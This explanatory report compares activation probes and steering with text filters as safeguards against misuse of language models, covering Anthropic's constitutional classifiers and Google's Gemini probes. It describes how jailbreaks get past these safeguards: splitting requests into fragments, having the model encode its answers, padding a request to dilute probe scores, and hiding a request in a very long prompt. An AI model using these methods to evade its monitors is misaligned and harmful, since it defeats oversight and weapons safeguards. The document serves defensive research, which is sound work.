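# Controlling generative AI through its internals, compared with input and output filters

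## Two places to control a model: its text and its activations

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The companies that run these models want to stop some uses and keep others. For example, a model that helps a hospital secure its network can also help someone break into it. Companies can restrict a model in two places. A *text filter* is a separate program that judges the model's input, its output, or both. *Internal control* works on the numbers the model computes in between. A developer can read those numbers to detect a harmful request, change them to alter the reply, or train the model on them so that the change lasts.

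Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to control a model. Prompting places written instructions ahead of the user's message. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) describes prompting as the de facto way to control a language model, because developers already train models heavily to follow instructions, and advises researchers to start every comparison with it. Internal control is worth using only where it does better than a prompt, a fine-tuned model or a text filter, so the useful evidence about it comes from comparisons with those methods.

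### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). In each layer, an attention step copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

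Most internal control depends on how each layer in this design updates the vector it receives: it computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts this feature at the centre of its account. The running total, called the *residual stream*, equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It holds a few hundred numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

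After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the final vector and a stored vector for that token, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The model turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick a token. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

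Layers only add to the residual stream, so anything a developer adds at layer 10 stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. But the individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match and get the same output. Researchers therefore look for meaningful *directions*, which combine many of the numbers.

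A check on activations can also raise an alarm before the model writes any harmful text, because the model computes activations for the entire prompt before it writes the first token of its reply. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested such a check at the company Reflection AI by replaying successful attacks recorded by an outside red team (testers who attack a system to find its faults). Most of the alarms came before the answer began. An input filter can act just as early, but it has to run a second model over the text.

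### Text filters

For the second model, some developers fine-tune a large language model to write out its verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. Others train a smaller network that reads the text once and returns a label. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues for the smaller network because moderation is a bounded labelling decision. In its experiments, a single-pass classifier performed about as well as a far larger reasoning model, though the paper notes that this may only be because the usual tests are too easy for reasoning to help.

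A text filter needs only the text from the model it guards, so it can be moved from one model to another. However, it must interpret each request from scratch, even though the guarded model has already done much of that work.

### Reading activations

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave researchers the basic tool for reading a network's activations. They fitted a small classifier, called a probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network and measured how well it could name the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points, because a probe takes a measurement without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% near the input to 31% near the end. The error fell because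 the layers rearrange the information in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier can use, though they cannot add information about the picture that the pixels lack.

Alain and Bengio wanted to diagnose networks, not restrain them. A safety probe puts the same tool to work on a language model. It takes an activation h and returns a probability that the text is harmful:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

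Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is an offset. Training on labelled examples sets both. Real activations are long, but a short example could have h = (3, −1, 2), w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −4. The dot product w·h is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, adding b gives 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. An operator who flags every score above 0.5 would flag this token, but one who uses a threshold of 0.9 would let it pass.

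*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula at every token of a conversation, with the activations from all layers joined into one long vector. Alfano and colleagues built a slightly more elaborate probe that keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so a score can reflect what the user asked several messages ago. It has about 350,000 trainable numbers, a tiny fraction of those in the model it monitors.

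### Writing to activations

Seven years after the first probes, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that simple arithmetic on activations changes what a language model writes. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. They then added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it continued a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model produced an insult, while the steered model produced a declaration of love. A vector built from the word "weddings" made GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, mention weddings in more than 90% of its continuations at the best layer, against about 2% without it. The method needed only two prompts to build a vector, whereas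 earlier researchers had run a slow search for each one.

A single pair of prompts carries its own accidents of wording, and a common variant averages over two sets of examples. ACL's *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025), a tutorial from the yearly conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, calls the result a difference in means:

v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

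h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from whatever set A has in common. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (4, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 3), whose mean is (3, 1, 2), and two harmless ones give (0, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), whose mean is (1, 0, 0). Then v = (2, 1, 2). Steering the earlier activation (3, −1, 2) with α = 1 changes it to (5, 0, 4) and raises the probe's score from 0.73 to 0.99.

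Sometimes a developer wants to take a concept out of an activation entirely. For that, scale v to length one. The length of (2, 1, 2) is 3, so the unit direction is r = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Then subtract however much of r the activation contains:

h' = h − (h·r)r

For h = (3, −1, 2), h·r is 3, and subtracting 3r leaves (1, −2, 0). Its dot product with r is zero, and the probe's score falls to 0.05. Steering with α = −1 gives the same result here, but would not for most activations. For example, the harmless mean (1, 0, 0) contains little of r, so removal subtracts only about (0.44, 0.22, 0.44) from it, while steering with α = −1 still subtracts (2, 1, 2). Because a fixed steering vector moves harmless requests as far as harmful ones, some developers use *conditional steering*, which adds the vector only when the activations meet a set condition.

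In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) grouped these operations into one programme, divided it into reading and control, and added a way of training on activations. They run the same text through a frozen copy of the model under two contrasting instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, and take the difference between the activations. They then train small extra weight matrices until the model, given the text without either instruction, produces activations shifted by that difference. The matrices are then merged into the model's weights, so the shift adds no computation when the model is used.

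Feature editing starts from a larger set of directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few parts, called *features*, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. A developer can then turn a single feature up or down.

A direction in a model's activations that predicts a behaviour well may still be useless for changing it. Zou and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from interventions as well as correlation. Strengthening the direction should change the behaviour, removing it should weaken the behaviour, and putting it back should restore the behaviour.

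### The assumption that concepts are directions

The formulas above all rest on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three claims that go by that name. The first, about geometry, is that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second, about measurement, is that a linear probe can detect the concept. The third, about intervention, is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones. They proved that the three claims are connected, and they found such directions in a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 for concepts including gender and the choice between English and French.

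Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas Turner and colleagues found steering most effective in the middle layers. The removal formula also assumes that an ordinary dot product measures how much of a concept an activation contains. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine whether it does, because one can transform the final activations and the vocabulary's vectors together in a way that keeps every prediction the same but changes the angles between concepts. They propose a different product, computed from the statistics of the vocabulary.

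The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all the concepts a network uses are directions. This is probably false, since researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some concepts are directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) defends steering on roughly the weak version, arguing that even approximate or local linearity is a useful basis for it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warns safety researchers against building on the hypothesis at all.

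The weak version leaves a developer to check each concept in each model, and the result can depend on which concept the developer chooses. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. A company's definition of "harmful" may likewise fail to match any distinction the network represents. Probes also pick up coincidental correlations in the training data. Park and colleagues observe that if the French text in that data is mostly about men, a probe for French can partly become a probe for men, and it will then make mistakes on French text about women.

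### Measuring a safeguard

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly flags. It has to be very low because harmless use is so common. If 100 of every million conversations are harmful, a safeguard with a false-positive rate of 1% would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to catch at most 100 harmful ones. The unit used to measure the rate also matters. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by whole sessions because one false alarm can ruin hours of legitimate work.

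*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts to get harmful output that succeed. In the replayed attacks on Reflection AI's model, the probe cut it from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that the attackers tried to obtain. Without the probe, 77 of them had at least one success. The attackers had also received no feedback from the probe, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform against people who can adapt to it.

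Lowering a safeguard's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people, and any safeguard can reach a perfect detection rate by blocking everything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that some of the smaller candidate models for a text filter let fewer attacks through but blocked too much legitimate traffic to be usable. A fair comparison therefore measures how many attacks each safeguard stops at the same false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the probes and text filters they compare to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

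Detectors set to the same false-positive limit on one dataset can have different false-positive rates on another. Alfano and colleagues set their probe and several text filters to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in one dataset, then tested them on isolated cybersecurity questions. The probe caught 67.6% of the harmful questions and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while a filter built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. Across the whole range of false-positive rates below 10%, the filter performed slightly better.

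*Compute overhead* is the extra computation that a safeguard adds, as a share of some baseline, which needs to be stated. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an overhead of 23.7% relative to running the model alone. Cunningham and colleagues report 3.5% for a later system, but relative to the computation used by an earlier safeguard, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. One common way to save computation is a *cascade*, in which a check that uses little computation runs on all traffic and passes only doubtful cases to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object-detection software from 2001.

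*Latency* is the extra time a user waits. It can grow even when the added arithmetic is trivial, because the system holds back each token until its score is ready. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues found that the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe shared a chip with the model.

*Coverage* is the range of harms, inputs and situations in which a safeguard works. The probe trailed slightly on isolated questions, but in long sessions where the model used software tools, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the Kimi K3 filter. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, and the probe had been trained on this kind of material. The probe covers only cyber misuse. Extending it to biological weapons would require new labeled examples, whereas an operator can adapt a prompted text filter to a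 new harm by rewriting its instructions.

### Who can use internal control

A business that rents a model over the internet receives only text. It can write a prompt and add a text filter, but it cannot attach a probe or add a steering vector unless the provider offers that service. Only those who hold the weights or run the serving system can control the model's internals directly, such as the company that built the model or anyone who has downloaded one with public weights. Even they need software that exposes activations while the model runs. ACL lists support from inference engines, the programs that serve models to users, as a requirement for steering. Alfano and colleagues had to build their probe into two of these engines, vLLM and SGLang.

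With internal control, a developer also has to train and test probes and vectors again for each new model, whereas a text filter can stay in place. Each model has its own activation space, and Lee and colleagues stress that evidence of a linear direction in one model does not guarantee that the next model has one. Access to the weights also makes tampering as easy as protection, because someone who can add a direction that makes a model refuse can also remove it.

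## Anthropic's classifiers: from reading text to reading activations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two generations of a safeguard meant only to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first generation classified only text. The second added a probe that reads the model's activations, and Anthropic compared it with text classifiers on the same attacks.

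A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic most wants to stop *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who described the first generation of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up, because the work takes many steps and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. On this view, a safeguard can work even if it occasionally lets a harmful answer through.

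### The first generation: two text filters

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues used a language model with no refusal training to write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompted a model to invent further attacks. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real harmful conversations.

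The team fine-tuned two language models on this data as classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user has sent. The output classifier reads only Claude's reply, and it produces a score after every token because users see the reply as Claude writes it. Each score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, given the part written so far. If a score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

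Anthropic first tested a prototype set to be very strict. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. No single attack got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result shows little about how well a usable safeguard would work.

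For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate on computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant in its February 2025 announcement. When they applied the same method to a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. A classifier's refusal rate therefore depends on which rules it enforces as well as how accurately it enforces them.

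Anthropic then let the public attack the chemical-weapons safeguard for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The test was easier for attackers in some ways, because an automatic grader told them how well they were doing and Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week, as it could in normal operation.

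### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless and scatters them through the input, and the model puts them together. In the other, the input leads the model to disguise its answer, and the output classifier cannot decode the answer because it does not receive the input.

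These attacks can also make the model less capable, so an attacker who uses them to get past the filters may get worse answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 summary for general readers, reports that some attacks cut the model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied from attack to attack, and Anthropic expects people to find attacks that do less damage to the answers.

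In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To compare the systems, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 0.0187 of these per thousand attempts against the two filters and 0.0089 against the exchange classifier. However, the exchange classifier used 50% more computation.

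Anthropic then built a cascade, with a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. It needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, and red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate. A flag from the smaller classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the smaller classifier's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. However, an attack that the smaller classifier misses never reaches the larger one.

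### How a probe compares with text classifiers of different sizes

The small classifier in a cascade runs on every conversation, so most of the remaining savings have to come from there. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied possible replacements in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They compared detectors that reuse the guarded model's computation with separate text classifiers of four sizes, and trained them all on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The harmful test cases were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, some with disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 inputs from the red-teaming of the first-generation classifiers.

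Anthropic's researchers tested three probes. The first scored the average activation over the whole prompt. It worked badly on long prompts, where a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. The second scored each token separately and used the highest value of a moving average of those scores. For the third, the researchers added a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and probed the activation at the last token. They also tried retraining a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier. The copy takes in activations that the guarded model has already computed, and the guarded model itself stays the same.

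The table compares each method with the text classifiers it came closest to. It expresses the computation they use as a share of the guarded model's. The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of the model's design secret.

| Method | Extra computation | Detection compared with separate text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
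| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with a classifier costing 25% |

Detection here means the average detection rate across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The average is taken on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The researchers call this measure log-space AUROC.

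On examples like those it had trained on, the retrained layer made errors typical of much smaller classifiers, but it did much better on the test attacks than those results would suggest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think it performed better on unfamiliar attacks because it builds on the activations of a large model. Retraining more layers, up to sixteen, brought no clear improvement.

They also worked out what each method would cost as the first stage of a cascade:

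total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that go on to the second stage. Suppose the first stage is a probe costing 0.1%, and the second is a classifier as large as the guarded model, costing 100%. If 5% of harmless prompts go on, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1%. The second stage accounts for nearly all of it. In the experiments, cascades that began with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cost less than a tenth as much as running the large classifier on everything, with no significant loss of accuracy.

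Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage often clears harmless prompts that the large classifier would wrongly flag. That benefit may disappear when attackers learn to get past the first stage. Part of the test data came from red-teamers who had been attacking different safeguards on different models, and nobody had tried to defeat these probes directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that under direct attack, probes could be weaker than separate classifiers, partly because probes are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. They also note that longer training could improve the small text classifiers.

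### The streaming probe, step by step

The 2025 study examined only prompts. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues needed a probe that could monitor a reply as Claude wrote it and stop it partway.

At each token, the probe computes a score z from the activations of all layers, and the sigmoid function turns z into a probability of harm. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe reads 188,416 numbers and needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

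Scores for single tokens jump around, because one alarming word can produce a high score in a harmless sentence. During training, the probe therefore uses the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 13. The token scoring 13 would give a probability of harm of almost 1 on its own, but the average of all sixteen scores is −2, which gives about 0.12.

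The harder problem is that each training label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Two conversations might start with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous and is labelled "harmful" while the other stays harmless. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the shared paragraph safe in the first conversation and for calling it dangerous in the second. The best compromise would be to give the paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

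Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight to the places where the probe's score is highest:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σ wₜ × ℓ(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

The first sum runs over all positions s in the conversation and the second over all positions t. The label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The number τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

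For example, a conversation might have just three averaged scores: −4, −4 and 2. Their weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last score. The table compares this loss with a plain average of the three penalties.

| True label | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the conversation is harmful, the probe did well, because it gave low scores during the harmless opening and raised an alarm later. The plain average still penalizes it heavily for the opening, while the weighted loss barely penalizes it. If the conversation is harmless, the alarm at the end was a mistake, and the weighted loss penalizes it nearly three times as much as the plain average does. The weighted loss therefore suits a live system, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

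When the probe is in use, a simpler running average replaces the 16-token window:

mₜ = γzₜ + (1 − γ)mₜ₋₁

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores lose weight. For each conversation in progress, the system needs to store only the previous value of m, whereas a window would require 16 scores.

The January 2026 preprint describes the training loss in this form. The version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, seems to apply the weights a step earlier. According to a summary on the website PaperNotes, it takes a weighted average of the scores and then computes a single penalty for the conversation. In the three-score example, this would change the losses only slightly, from 0.15 and 2.12 to 0.13 and 2.10. The abstracts of both versions give the same main results.

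### Which parts of the design mattered

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The team compared the probe with two text classifiers, a "small" one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an "extra-small" one about a third of that size. With all three set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one.

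Attacks on the probe succeeded about 1.4% of the time when it read every layer, and more often as the team removed layers. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens and weighting the loss each helped, and the best version used both. Averaging over a window of around 16 tokens worked better than using a much shorter or longer one. The weighted loss also worked better than the method Sharma and colleagues had used to train their output classifier, in which training gradually shifts towards the highest score so far.

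In the test, the team cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover very long inputs, where Google's researchers have found that probes can fail. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, although all three refused the same share of ordinary chats.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

The probe's errors were as useful as its low compute requirements. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the red-team exchanges by each detector's harmfulness score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The probe agreed less with the small text classifier than the two text classifiers agreed with each other, even though the probe had learned from the same kind of data and partly from another text classifier's scores.

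When two detectors make different mistakes, averaging their scores can correct some of those mistakes. The probe and the small classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they tested on, so the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because weighting them equally worked almost as well as the best weights.

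An outside comparison also found that the two approaches have different strengths. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a probe and several text filters on 105,000 samples. The probe's detection rate for jailbreaks was 30.6 percentage points higher than that of one of the filters (at false-positive rates of 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for the filter). But the same filter caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests in conversation, the material it had been trained for, compared with 64.7% for the probe.

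These differences may not persist when attackers adapt to a particular safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two small, older models. No two safeguards had weaknesses that overlapped measurably less than the weaknesses found by two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. These results may not apply to Claude, but they are a reason to test a combined system as a whole, as Anthropic did.

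### The production system

In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier at the front of the cascade. It reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore still affects the result after the probe has passed an exchange on. If the probe gives a score of 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This points slightly towards harmless, although the probe alone was fairly confident that the exchange was harmful.

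Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning they recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have blocked about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system, which is far too many.

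The table compares the four systems. The computation figures take the older design with separate input and output classifiers as 100%.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
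| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The system with the probe uses about an eighth as much computation as the cascade of text classifiers, and about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that its overhead would be roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4, a larger model. This fits the other published figures, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, although the older system in the table may not have had exactly that overhead.

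### How far the robustness figures go

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate comes from one successful attack, compared with two against the exchange classifier in slightly more attempts. If both systems were equally easy to break and the three successes fell at random across all the attempts, the production system would have one or none of them about 55% of the time. The comparison is therefore no evidence that adding the probe made the safeguard harder to break.

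The evidence for judging whole exchanges is somewhat stronger. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. By the same calculation, a difference at least this large in their favour would appear by chance about 4% of the time. But the calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, whereas one skilled person may make thousands of related attempts, and different people attacked different systems.

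The rules also changed between tests. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions, gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the cascades look weaker than they are. The team estimates that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the production system and that the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The evidence supports the conclusion that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its classifiers need without any visible loss of robustness, which is a more modest claim than the table suggests.

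Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what Claude writes more easily than what it computes internally. The published tests don't settle this, because the human red-teamers attacked the complete system, and the tests of the probe alone used a fixed set of old attacks.

### Two refusal rates for the older system

Anthropic has published two refusal figures for the first generation, and they measure different things. Sharma and colleagues found that adding an early chemical-weapons safeguard to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A later implementation of the two-classifier design refused 0.073% of traffic in its first week of real use. The later system was trained differently, and the earlier sample was small enough that the true increase could have been much lower.

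The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. Compared with the cascade of two text classifiers, which refused 0.036%, refusals rose by about 39%. The probe saved computation but seems to have slightly increased refusals, although the measurements come from different periods.

None of these rates is strictly a false-positive rate either. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones.

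### Reducing false alarms about science

The probe may flag legitimate science because of how it was trained. The weighted loss concentrates on the highest-scoring stretch of a conversation, which in a biologist's chat may be the stretch with the most pathogen names. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, follows up on this problem. It notes that the false alarms persisted although the training data included plenty of harmless science, so more of the same data might not fix them.

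During training, the probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows in a conversation, so a single stretch of technical vocabulary is no longer enough to trigger a confident alarm. For harmless conversations, a penalty also discourages scores that rise sharply in one place. Applying that penalty to harmful conversations as well did not bring the same benefit, since harmful intent can show up in several places.

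The new method's reported improvement in detection rate over strong earlier probes is 35.55% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gains were smaller on the chemical-weapons tests, where it beat the earlier Anthropic probe design by 1.7 to 2.8 points on log-space AUROC, depending on the model. For one of the three models, the difference was within the variation between training runs.

The choice of which activations to probe mattered more in some cases. Most researchers probe the residual stream, but He and colleagues got better results from the separate outputs of the attention steps or feed-forward networks, before the model adds them to the stream. In chemistry, switching to the feed-forward outputs improved the score by 6.6 to 12 points.

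They also compared their probe with a text classifier, which they made by fine-tuning the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The probe had 262,000 trainable numbers and the classifier's added part had about 90 million. These are their log-space AUROC scores:

| Test | Probe | Fine-tuned text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemistry | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.50% | 74.00% |

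The probe did well in the two areas where experts had helped write detailed rules, but it performed worse than the classifier on a broader, more loosely defined set of conversations. Those conversations were also much shorter, around 300 tokens compared with about 3,000, so the probe had less text to draw on.

Another experiment shows why activations can help detect disguised requests. He and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in codes that it couldn't read, and the probe did little better than guessing. They then fine-tuned the model to understand the codes. The same probe, without retraining, could then separate harmful from harmless requests almost as well as in plain text. Once the model could work out what a request meant, its activations represented that meaning in a form the probe could already detect.

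The new probe still made more mistakes in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where harmless discussion can keep scores high for many windows in a row. The tests also used only fixed attacks. Someone who knew how the probe worked might pad a harmful request with enough ordinary text to keep the scores down.

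## Google's probes for Gemini: accuracy on unfamiliar traffic

Anthropic tested its probe on prompts of up to 20,000 tokens, but Google's Gemini models accept about a million, enough to hold several large software projects. In January 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe trained on short prompts could miss almost every such request placed inside a very long prompt. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on.

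Google's probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations at a single layer, halfway through the model. They classify only what the user sends, while the Claude probe also monitors the reply.

### Why cyber misuse is hard to detect

People who defend software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it. Security experts at Google collected harmless requests that look like attacks. The study calls these "hard negatives". One is a question about how the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax worked. Others are requests to check code for weaknesses, or come from students on security training sites. Ordinary programming requests, which are far more common, also look somewhat like attacks. A probe that only recognised security vocabulary would therefore interrupt many legitimate users.

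Conversations add another difficulty, because a user can start with innocent questions and reveal a harmful aim only after several messages. The researchers generated conversations like this, along with harmless ones that develop similarly.

### How averaging hides a short attack

A probe scores each token, so a verdict on the whole prompt requires combining those scores. The simplest method is to average them.

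Suppose a probe averages its scores across all tokens and flags any prompt with an average above zero. A harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same passage is in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99, and the probe misses it. In this example, the probe misses the passage once the prompt reaches 120 tokens. The long prompts in Google's tests had more than 900,000 tokens on average.

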